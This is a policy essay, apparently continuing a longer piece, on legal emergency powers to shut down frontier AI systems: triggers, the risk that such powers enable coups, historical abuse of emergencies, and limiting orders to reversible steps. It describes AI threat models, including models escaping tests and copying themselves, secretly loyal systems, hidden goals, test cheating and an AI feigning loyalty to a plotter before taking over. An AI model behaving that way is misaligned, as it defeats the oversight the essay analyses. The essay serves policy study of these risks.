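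In the Anthropic case, according to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. In the Commons debate on the British bill, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah described the decision as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The US government objected to what the models could do, but under the Kill Switch Act an ability is a covered incident only if the system hides it. Officials with the same worry would still need the export law or another power that Congress didn't design for AI.

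A slower procedure is better suited to dangerous abilities. A developer usually has weeks between testing a model and releasing it, and longer before it trains the next one, so the government has time to give notice and hold a hearing. The AISI clause takes roughly this approach, with safety standards, inspections and a right to be heard. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments be able to block risky training. Decisions to do so would depend on forecasts of what a model might do, which are easier to dispute than a log of what it has done. This is another reason to keep such decisions separate from an emergency power that one official can use overnight.

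### A stolen model, a false alarm and a small company

Suppose thieves copy an American company's model and run it abroad. Under the Kill Switch Act, the theft is not a covered incident, because the bill mentions a system that gains access to its own weights but not a person who takes them. If the stolen copy later kills ten people, the deaths would arguably be a covered incident, because the developer did not intend them. The Secretary would then have power over the developer, but shutting down the original would not stop the copy. A trigger written for theft would have to apply while the weights are still being copied out, and would allow an order to a network provider.

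If the 2 a.m. report is a false alarm caused by a fault in a log file, no covered incident has occurred and the American Secretary has no right to give an order. But the Secretary does not know this at the time, and the bill does not explain how far an honest mistake affects the order. The British wording is better because an order based on reasonable grounds is lawful even if the grounds turn out to be false. This may make an honest minister less likely to delay dangerously out of fear. Under the British clauses, a court could still order compensation for the mistake.

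To have reasonable grounds, an official should have made some effort to check the evidence. A single log file is weak evidence because one fault can explain all of it. If the company's network provider also sees a large transfer to an unfamiliar address, a single fault is a much less likely explanation. Asking the provider might take twenty minutes, during which the official can have the shutdown prepared.

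A firm with $100 million in yearly revenue could train or rent a system as dangerous as a large competitor's. If that system escaped, the Secretary could not give the firm an order under the Kill Switch Act, however clear the evidence, because the firm's revenue is below the bill's threshold. The bill requires the Secretary to update its definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the department could lower the threshold, but not in the middle of an emergency. These updates also let the Secretary, who holds the shutdown power, decide how many companies it covers.

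The threshold of $100 million in computing costs has a subtler fault, because it depends on the current market price of cloud computing. If that price halved, a system built with $150 million worth of computing would count as a $75 million system and fall outside the law, although it would be just as capable. Revenue and cost are poor criteria for deciding whom the government may stop in an emergency, though they are reasonable for deciding who must pay for shutdown equipment and regular reporting, which small firms may not be able to afford. The British last-resort clauses have no revenue threshold.

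### Does a national switch achieve anything?

The British government has a more basic objection to these powers. On September 11, 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government's reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC, is that a block covering only Britain would achieve little while people in other countries could go on using such models and building new ones.

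Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. This is a good argument against a switch that only cuts off British users. A dangerous model in California would keep running, and attackers abroad could still use it against British targets after British defenders had lost access. That loss could be serious, since two government pilot programmes have used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses across 18 departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

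The argument is much weaker when the dangerous system is running in Britain. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest market for data centres. If a system had copied itself to machines there, an American order would have no legal force over the companies that run them. To succeed, an international response would have to include shutting down those machines, though that alone would not end the emergency if copies existed in other countries.

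The objection is also weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based. An American order could shut down many of the most capable systems for users everywhere, though not copies of models whose weights anyone can download.

The British government does not seem to fully believe its own argument. A week before it rejected the kill switch, the Lords already had before them its proposed supplier power, which would let a minister order an electricity company to stop using a foreign AI product. The product would stay available everywhere else, so the order would protect only that company, but that is often all a national government can do. The trigger is also far looser than the one in the last-resort clauses, because the minister need only consider that a risk to national security "could arise" and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The minister could also forbid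 the company to reveal that the order exists.

This power would not stop a rogue system running in rented space in a British data centre, because it covers what the customer buys rather than what a tenant does. Ministers might try to use another part of the bill, which lets them direct regulated firms for national security purposes. Britain could then have a shutdown power that Parliament never debated as such. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was still working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how companies should report near misses.

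### A narrower trigger

A better trigger could combine the working definition of loss of control (unintended behaviour that the usual controls fail to stop) with facts that records can show. For example, a law could let an official act when records show that a system has entered or copied itself to computers without their owners' permission, or that someone is moving a model's weights out without authority. The company would also have to be unable to stop this, or have failed to do so within an hour of the official's request. In the fastest cases, such as a theft that takes 13 minutes, the official could act without waiting the hour but would have to record why.

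This wording would have worked reasonably well in 2026. An official who knew of OpenAI's alert on June 27 could have asked the company to stop the test and, an hour later, ordered it to do so. The official would have had no power over a coding assistant that cheats on a test, because it has not entered anyone else's computer. For the two Anthropic models, the official would have had to use the slower procedure for dangerous abilities. The same rules would apply whatever the company's size.

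A list of specific triggers will miss emergencies that its drafters did not foresee. For example, an AI system might do enormous damage by persuading people to act for it, without breaking into any computer. A legislature could add a general clause for threats of comparable gravity, but require a second, independent official to agree before anyone uses it. One official could still act alone on the listed triggers, because others can check those facts. The second approval would add ten minutes only when officials use the general clause, which requires a vaguer judgement.

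## How emergency authority over AI could be used to seize power

Although a narrow trigger restrains honest officials, a dishonest one can evade it by lying about the logs. That lie alone only stops an AI system for a while, and the people responsible can still lose the next election or go to prison. To seize power, a leader must also turn temporary authority over AI systems into lasting control over the voters, judges and officials who could otherwise remove that leader. There are at least five ways to do this, and a real attempt would probably combine several.

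### Declaring a false emergency

The simplest case starts with a real but minor incident. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment and engineers contain it within an hour, but the president announces that a rogue AI is attacking the country. The announcement is dishonest, but it becomes part of a power seizure only when the president uses it to claim powers that have little to do with the incident, such as detaining opponents or postponing an election.

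A government could also stage the incident. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. In one scenario, a head of state has sole use of AI systems that far surpass people at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. He uses them to attack his own country's critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. Without such systems, an attack on that scale would need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plot.

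Leaders will easily find a pretext for declaring an AI emergency. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare one, but a president who wanted to do so could now quote a political opponent in support. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic AI may lead officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has happened.

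Governments do not always exploit an apparent emergency. In November 2026, a run of outages and attacks hit Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration, and the Trump administration could have blamed a single enemy. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that, after an investigation, the administration insisted the incidents were not linked. Its response is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what a government would do just before an election it expected to lose.

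Goitein reports that American courts have been reluctant to question a president's claim that an emergency exists. In several cases about deportations under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, judges held that they could interpret the law's wording but had to accept the president's version of the facts. In an AI emergency, the government could classify the evidence, and a judge who deferred on the facts would have little left to decide.

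### Shutting down rivals' systems

Suppose three companies have models with the same dangerous flaw, and an ally of the president runs one of the companies. An official orders the other two to suspend their models for a month. A court might uphold each order because the flaw is real. The abuse is apparent only when someone compares the companies that received orders with the one that did not, so a judge who examines one order at a time could miss it.

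The suspension becomes a step towards a power seizure if the spared company gains a lead that its rivals cannot close. At the current pace of AI progress, the rivals would mainly lose customers during a month's suspension. But Forethought argues that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress may speed up so much that a delay of a few months leaves an enormous gap. As an illustration, if the spared company made a year's worth of ordinary progress during that month, its rivals would return a year behind.

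Officials have already used national security powers to pressure a single AI company. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who argued that this label is only for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, and that the threat was a message to every American company to do business on the government's terms. The dispute shows that a legal tool meant for one purpose can be used to punish a particular developer, though it doesn't show that officials intended to seize power.

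### Taking custody of models and computers

After a model escapes or someone tries to steal it, a government may have good reasons to put the model's weights under guard, as Wasil and colleagues recommend. Custody becomes dangerous when the people holding the model start to use it and nobody else can. This change would be hard to notice because the security would look the same from outside.

Forethought warns of "exclusive access", where only a few people can use AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Groups can keep one another in check when many of them have such systems, but if only a handful of people do, they may have more skilled labour at their disposal than everyone who might resist.

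Safety measures can produce this situation. A government worried about theft might merge several AI projects into one and give only a few cleared staff access to the most dangerous abilities. These limits may not apply to a head of state, who can demand access on national security grounds. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project takes over. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into the systems that the armed forces later buy. Officials who sign a custody order therefore also have to consider whether the person given custody might misuse the systems.

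Forethought recommends avoiding a single AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends sharing strong capabilities with the public or, where that is too dangerous, with auditors and several branches of government. Wider access weakens security because each additional group is another target for thieves. A shutdown order avoids much of this difficulty because the official who issues it cannot use the system while it is shut down.

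A government may have to decide quickly who should have custody of AI systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says any government-led AI project will probably begin as a response to a crisis, when officials use whatever plan already exists. It recommends drafting a plan now that divides control among several parties and includes outside audits and an expiry clause. It also notes that under a recent executive order, parts of the American government can use new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

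### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and some of them may stall, refuse or go to the press. In December 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders after their president declared martial law. In an emergency, a leader can credibly argue for replacing such people with AI systems because the incident is moving too fast for ordinary staff or because some of them may be working for the enemy. Replacing them is often lawful, but it could allow the leader to seize power if the AI systems follow illegal orders.

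Forethought distinguishes open loyalty from secret loyalty. An openly loyal system might be a military robot trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first when they conflict. People could object to that design, but would probably object less during a war or pandemic. A secretly loyal system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, although in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover.

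Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* explains why replacing human officials with AI would matter even without a coup. The risk of prosecution under the next president may deter an official from carrying out an illegal order, but it would not deter an AI agent. Developers would also build government systems to keep secrets, so journalists and Congress would hear of fewer scandals. The systems could finish an unlawful operation before a court could forbid it, and the government's role might be hard to prove.

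After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, under which his government jailed more than 40,000 people and fired more than 140,000, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Today, a government that fires so many people has to find loyal replacements or leave their work undone. Capable AI could remove that obstacle by doing the work.

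AI could also make it harder to seize power. If developers trained government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, and nobody could secretly change that training, a leader might find it harder to get such orders carried out by AI than by people, who can be bribed or frightened. Much therefore depends on who controls the training, and during an emergency that may well be the executive.

### Extending the emergency

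A leader can also refuse to let an emergency end. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* recounts how Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency in 2016 and repeatedly renewed it, ruling by decree while the legislature lost its role. The first declaration responded to a real financial crisis. An extension becomes a seizure of power when the government uses the original danger only as an excuse to stay in office.

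In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture republished by the Institute for Law and AI, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI may make this much easier in the United States. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the real limit on presidents' emergency powers has been that emergencies ended, but that AI gives adversaries a lasting ability to attack, so there may always be a threat to point to.

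In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack American infrastructure. Within hours the president orders AI systems to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, and the next emergency adds to it. The president can do this because he acts before Congress can react, classifies the details, and faces judges who usually defer on national security. Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as an emergency.

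American emergencies had stopped ending long before AI could have been the reason, which complicates this argument. Rozenshtein mentions that more than 40 national emergencies are still in force. Many are routine sanctions on foreign countries and do little to keep anyone in power. AI would matter most by adding powers far more useful for that purpose to a declaration that never lapses.

The monitoring systems a government installs during an AI emergency may do more damage than its legal powers. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, Huq tentatively concluded that emergency powers were not the main way terrorism might weaken a democracy, and that the growth of the state's security apparatus and the effect of fear on politics seemed more harmful. If the same is true of AI emergencies, an expiry clause should also require the government to remove the monitoring systems it installed, because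 the surveillance would otherwise continue after the order ends.

### Secrecy and deference

Some of these routes work only if people do not know what is happening. Others work openly, as long as the people who could object give in.

| Route | What the leader must hide | Who must give way |
|---|---|---|
| False emergency | What the logs show, and any part in staging the incident | Judges and legislators who accept the government's facts |
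| Shutting down rivals | Little, except the motive for sparing an ally | Courts that review each order separately |
| Custody and exclusive use | Who is using the model, and for what | Officials who accept that safety requires a small circle |
| AI in place of officials | Nothing if the loyalty is open, everything if it is secret | A legislature that pays for the systems |
| Extending the emergency | Little | Legislators who renew it or lack the votes to end it |

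Publicity is a good defence against secret attempts to seize power. If several independent people can read the logs, a false emergency is hard to sustain, and a record of who used a model would expose a custodian who used it for private ends. But publicity doesn't stop a leader who extends an emergency openly and has the votes to do so. Preventing that requires someone with the authority to refuse the extension and the power to enforce the refusal.

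The weak point of American emergency law is that Congress has little power to end an emergency the president wants to continue. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by majority vote without the president's signature, but a Supreme Court decision made that provision unconstitutional, according to Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. A president can now veto the resolution, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the border-wall emergency, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

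Even getting a vote on ending an emergency can be difficult. The law lets any member of Congress force one, but Goitein reports that House leaders blocked every effort to end Trump's second-term emergencies. Trump declared nine in his first eight months back in office, mostly to get around Congress on matters such as tariffs and energy. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind his worldwide tariffs did not authorise them, but by then the government had been collecting them for about ten months. If a leader used emergency powers to shut down rival AI systems, a similar delay might give them enough time to secure power before a court ruled against them.

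### Do emergencies lead to democratic decline?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency.

The researchers measured democratic erosion using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, collected by the V-Dem research institute. From these they identified 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They then combined the ratings with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other factors, such as economic development and inequality. In their article for Good Authority, they add that democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of the cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency.

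A 75 per cent increase can still leave the yearly risk low. If the risk that a democracy begins to decline were normally 2 per cent a year, it would be 3.5 per cent during an emergency. Ten years of continuous emergency would raise the total risk over that period from about 18 to 30 per cent. Most emergencies would still not lead to a decline, but few people would accept that much extra risk without a strong reason.

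The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version covering the same countries and years, put the increase at 59 per cent. The bigger problem is that emergencies and democratic decline may occur together without one causing the other. A riot or a civil war might cause both. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency because it is convenient, but would have found another way without one. And if an emergency closes newspapers, experts may lower a country's rating because of the emergency itself, even if the newspapers later reopen.

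In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz of the University of Hamburg examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found that emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared after domestic events that people had caused were. If emergency powers alone caused democratic decline, we would expect to see some after natural disasters too. The difference suggests that having an enemy to blame matters a lot, though governments may also claim milder powers after natural disasters.

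An AI emergency is the more dangerous kind because somebody built the system, somebody may have stolen or misused it, and a government can choose whom to accuse. Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate, and well-designed emergency rules. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to think the details of a shutdown law could matter.

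### India, Hungary and the United States

Individual cases can show how a government entrenches itself, but not how often this happens. Van Lit complains in a 2026 working paper that research on democratic decline rarely compares countries that declined with similar countries that did not.

In June 1975 an Indian court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law and barred her from elected office for six years. Less than two weeks later, at her request, the president declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". That night the authorities cut the electricity to newspaper offices in Delhi and began arresting opposition leaders. Over the next 21 months the government detained more than 100,000 people without trial. Parliament rewrote the election law in her favour and postponed the national election. Gandhi called the election in early 1977, apparently expecting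 to win, but lost. The next parliament replaced "internal disturbance" in the constitution with the much narrower "armed rebellion".

On March 30, 2020, early in the pandemic, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no expiry date. His government used decrees to take half of political parties' state funding for a pandemic fund, and to move a large factory's taxes from an opposition-run town to a county that his own party controlled. The government gave up these powers in June, but parliament had just made it easier to declare a new kind of health emergency. The government declared another state of emergency that autumn, and one over the war in Ukraine in 2022. Parliament was still extending the Ukraine emergency in 2025.

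Hungary also shows how hard it is to separate cause from effect. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid turn towards autocracy to 2010, ten years before the pandemic. By 2020 Orbán's party already had the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to change the constitution. The emergency made his position more comfortable, but it can hardly have been the main reason for it.

In the United States, by contrast, a president gave up emergency powers a little sooner than he wanted to. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed it in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency, so he had little to lose. A leader who depends on an emergency to stay in office would be far less likely to sign. Even Biden's government had tried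 to use an emergency power to forgive student debt after Congress failed to act, until the Supreme Court stopped it.

### Would a usurper need a new law?

A sceptic could still doubt that a shutdown law would add much danger, because presidents already have broad powers. Goitein lists standby powers to take over or shut down communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. A president who wants to silence a company or cut off its money could start with these powers.

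These powers are less useful against a data centre than they look. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators and other on-site power. A good shutdown law would fix such problems by requiring working equipment and staff who practise using it. But a president could use the same equipment just as effectively to switch off a rival's AI systems. The sceptic is therefore right about false declarations and endless extensions, which are already possible under existing law, but less so about selective shutdowns.

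A leader determined to seize power may ignore the law altogether, and no statute can stop them if enough people obey. After the 2020 election, one of Trump's lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under a law on economic sanctions. Trump did not do it, but according to Goitein he seriously considered it, even though the law gave him no such power.

Forethought suggests that most people who might seize power would act only if a clear opportunity arose, so removing opportunities could prevent most attempts. Legal authority also affects who obeys. A data centre's staff might ignore an order with no basis in law but would have little reason to refuse one that cites the relevant section of a statute. A badly written shutdown law could therefore lead staff to obey a usurper they might otherwise refuse.

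The strongest argument for a new law is that it might replace something worse, such as the export law that the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. As Britain's pandemic response showed, this works only if the new law stops the government from using the older powers. Governments can also be more likely to break strict rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. That may be because governments skip approval when it is hard to get, in which case the rule at least makes the violation easy to see.

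Other scholars defend emergency measures under certain conditions. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Chachko and Linos propose a test that courts could use to judge such measures. They intend it only for stable democracies where courts actively review government action and the measures have clear end dates. That limit is sensible, but someone seizing power would attack those conditions, so a country that met them when it adopted an emergency power might no longer meet them by the time someone abused it.

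Finally, the head of an AI company or an AI system itself could seize power, as well as a government. Forethought counts the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup. In one scenario, a government tries to break up a company that has grown too powerful, and the company's chief executive responds by having robots build an army of small drones. An AI system could also take over for itself, perhaps by pretending to be loyal to a human plotter until the coup succeeds. To counter either threat, a government would need to be able to stop a company's systems.

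This is a serious reason to have emergency authority, but only authority to stop a system. To halt an executive's drone factory or a disloyal model, officials do not need to run the model, choose who else may use it or put it to work inside the government. A law could grant the power to stop a system and leave those other decisions to a slower procedure involving more people. This would delay the government if it needed the captured model to fight another one, and a legislature would have to decide whether that rare case justifies a much more dangerous power.

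## Limiting emergency orders to reversible and narrowly specified actions

An official who can only stop AI systems still has a wide choice of actions, from closing one user's account to destroying the only copy of a model. A shutdown law can narrow that choice by limiting an official who acts alone to reversible measures, meaning those whose effects can be substantially undone if the order proves mistaken. It can also require every order to state specifically what must stop, for how long and why.

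### What it takes to undo an order

The American action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows why "reversible" needs a careful definition. On June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Two weeks after the letter, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

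Both models came back, so the order was reversible in one sense. Whether its effects were reversible is a harder question with four parts.

Anthropic could restore access, but it could not undo the 18 days its customers had gone without it. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the government had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. If a thief stole a hospital's records during that time through a weakness Fable 5 would have found, restoring access to the model would not undo the theft.

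The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them. An order is harder to reverse in practice if only the department that issued it can easily withdraw it, because withdrawal may look like admitting a mistake. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

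Once Lutnick had decided, Anthropic needed about a day to bring Fable 5 back. Nearly all of the delay came from waiting for the decision. A law that covers only how quickly engineers can restart a system will therefore miss most of the problem.

The government lifted the ban after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The safeguards were a benefit if the models really were too dangerous, but otherwise the company had to add them to end a ban that should never have been imposed.

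An action that is reversible at first can also become largely irreversible if it lasts. After an hour's pause in service, most customers will try again, but after a month some will have signed contracts with a competitor.

### Ranking the possible orders

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has practised the procedure, counted from the decision to lift the order.

| Order | Who suffers while it lasts | Time to undo | What may stay lost |
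|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a model down | Users who need fast answers, such as emergency doctors | Minutes | Very little |
| Suspend some accounts | Those customers and the people they serve | Minutes | Work they could not do meanwhile |
| Pause a model, keeping its weights | Everyone who uses it, including hospitals and utilities with no backup | Hours | Customers who have left |
| Isolate a data centre from the network | Every remote user of the site, including banks and hospitals that use no AI | Hours | Payments and messages that failed |
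| Cut a data centre's power | The same users, and staff who need the machines on site | One day to several | Unsaved data, evidence in memory, perhaps equipment |
| Take custody of the weights | Few people at first, if the company may keep running the model | Nobody can be sure | The developer's sole control of the model |
| Delete the weights | Everyone who relies on the model | Months of new training, if at all | The model and much of the evidence |

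Some orders that cause little disruption are harder to undo than orders that cause a lot. Isolating a data centre could within seconds stop a hospital from reading its patients' records, yet engineers can reconnect it the same afternoon. Taking custody of a model's weights might inconvenience nobody that day, but if the government later returns them, the company cannot check whether an official kept a copy. A law that ranked orders only by disruption would treat custody as one of the mildest.

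How badly a pause hurts a hospital or a utility depends on what it uses the model for. A hospital that drafts discharge letters with a model can write them by hand for a day. But if a hospital uses the model to pick out likely strokes among hundreds of scans, a pause will make some patients wait longer for treatment, which may harm them permanently. A power company may be able to forecast tomorrow's demand without its usual model, though less accurately. O'Grady (2026), who opposes American shutdown legislation, warns in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems.

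A backup can make the same order much less harmful. If the danger lies in a company's newest model, the hospital may be able to switch to the previous version while engineers investigate. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they expect its side effects to be manageable, and therefore recommends investing in backup supplies and power.

Slowing a model down is the mildest order in the table, but it can gain a good deal of time. If someone had cut OpenAI's agents to a tenth of their speed at Hugging Face, their 13 hours of work there might have taken more than five days, provided the agents' own speed was the limiting factor. Slowing a model has no effect on a small attack program it has already sent out, because that program runs elsewhere.

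If an official has to stop a whole site, isolating it is usually better than cutting its power. The machines keep running, so investigators can see what the system is doing, and equipment that protects people inside the building still works. Cutting the power makes sense if the system has found a connection that nobody can close.

### How sure must the official be?

Suppose that failing to act in a real emergency causes 100 units of harm. A short, reversible pause causes 1 unit whether or not the emergency is real, and an irreversible act, such as deleting the weights, causes 20. The cost-benefit test used for triggers divides the harm an order causes by the harm it could prevent. By that test, the pause is worth ordering when the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 per cent, while the irreversible act is better than waiting only when that chance exceeds 20 per cent.

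An official with a single suspicious log might reasonably put the chance of an emergency at 5 per cent, which is high enough to justify pausing an AI system but far too low to justify deleting it.

The 20 per cent threshold is still too low in most cases, because it compares deletion only with doing nothing. The official can usually pause the model first, investigate for a day, and delete it only if the emergency turns out to be real and requires it. If the pause holds for that day, this costs 1 unit for the pause, plus 20 units in the cases where deletion proves necessary. The expected costs look like this:

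| Chance that the emergency is real | Wait | Pause first, then delete only if it is real | Delete at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.5 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 7 | 20 |
| 97 per cent | 97 | 20.4 | 20 |

When the official is 30 per cent sure, deleting the model at once is better than waiting, but pausing first carries only about a third of the expected loss of immediate deletion. On these numbers, immediate deletion has the lowest expected loss only when the official is more than 95 per cent sure. Allowing for a possible later deletion raises the threshold for pausing only slightly, from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

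But the pause may fail. If a real emergency has a one in ten chance of getting past the pause and doing the full 100 units of harm, immediate deletion becomes the best choice when the probability that the emergency is real exceeds about 68 per cent. If the chance of failure is one in two, the threshold falls to about 32 per cent. Both figures assume that deletion always works, which it won't if the system has left a copy elsewhere. An official who asks to destroy a model should therefore have to explain why the danger is real and why a pause would not contain it.

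### Cheap orders as harassment

A threshold of 1 per cent is easy to abuse because it is easy to meet. Suppose a company has fifty alarms a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of being real. An official who orders a one-day pause after every alarm meets the threshold each time. Over the year the pauses cause 50 units of loss and avert an expected 100, so by this measure the official is doing well.

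In practice, no hospital or bank would keep using a model that was paused about once a week, so each pause would cost the company more than the one before. If the average cost rose to 3 units, the fifty pauses would cost 150 units and still avert only 100. An official who wanted to ruin the company could do it this way without giving any single order that looked unreasonable.

The June order raised this worry in practice. The R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that all software has vulnerabilities and asked whether the government could now switch off an American AI company every time one came to light. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the government said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the safeguards and build a cyberweapon, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, known to regulators and present in competing models.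 CEPA, another think tank, noted that Anthropic had to disable a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, while already in litigation with the same administration.

That litigation makes the suspicion of harassment easier to understand. In March the Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found that this attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive in June. But a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to fear a law that let officials order a pause as often as they liked on a 1 per cent chance of danger.

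A legislature can keep the low threshold for a first order and make repeat orders harder to issue. It could forbid a second order based on the same facts, and require another institution's consent for a third order against the same company within 90 days. The government could also publish how many days each company has spent under such orders. A court or a journalist could then see whether one company had lost forty days while its competitors had lost none, even if each order lasted only a day.

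### Making an order narrow

An emergency order needs limits on its target, action, duration and purpose, because a dishonest official can exploit whichever one the law does not limit.

The target is the system, account or building that the order covers. The June order was narrow as written, naming two models and applying only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. An official should therefore have to ask the company what it would switch off to comply. Asking takes five minutes, and in June officials would have learned that an order about foreigners would also cut off every American user.

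The action in an emergency order is what the recipient must do. An order to "contain the system" could be read in many ways, and a frightened company might delete its model to be safe. An order to "stop serving the model and keep its weights" is much harder to misread.

Each order needs an expiry clause, because an open-ended order leaves the company to prove that it is safe. If the order ends after 24 hours, the official has to come back with better evidence to extend it. Someone other than that official should decide on any extension, after hearing what the investigation has found so far. A first order need not last longer than a day, which is usually enough time to tell a fault in a log file from a system that is copying itself.

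An order may expire while the danger continues. In a real emergency, though, the evidence for an extension should be easy to produce after a day, and the company may keep the system off voluntarily. The reviewer could extend the order for a week at a time once the danger is clear.

An order's purpose matters most when the government decides whether to lift it. Officials had justified the June order by saying they feared users could get around the models' safeguards. When access returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune. He may have meant only security, but an official with such a vague aim could keep a model offline until its developer changed how it answers questions about the president. The law should require the government to lift an order once the stated danger has passed, and bar officials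 from demanding anything unrelated in return.

In the 2 a.m. case, a narrow order might require the company to stop one named model in one building and close that model's outside connections until 2 a.m. the next day. It would give the suspected copying as the reason, require the company to keep the weights and logs, and let two named hospitals use the previous version from another site. An official could dictate such an order in a few minutes from a prepared form.

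### What the American and Californian proposals allow

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill contains several of the right ideas but puts some of them in the wrong place.

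Congressman Ted Lieu said when he announced the bill that it would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer, told TechTarget that lawmakers were looking for a graduated response, which might slow a model down without stopping it. The text of the House bill is weaker than these descriptions suggest. Companies must be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down. Slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and moving its users to a backup are on a separate list that the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider when writing rules for companies.

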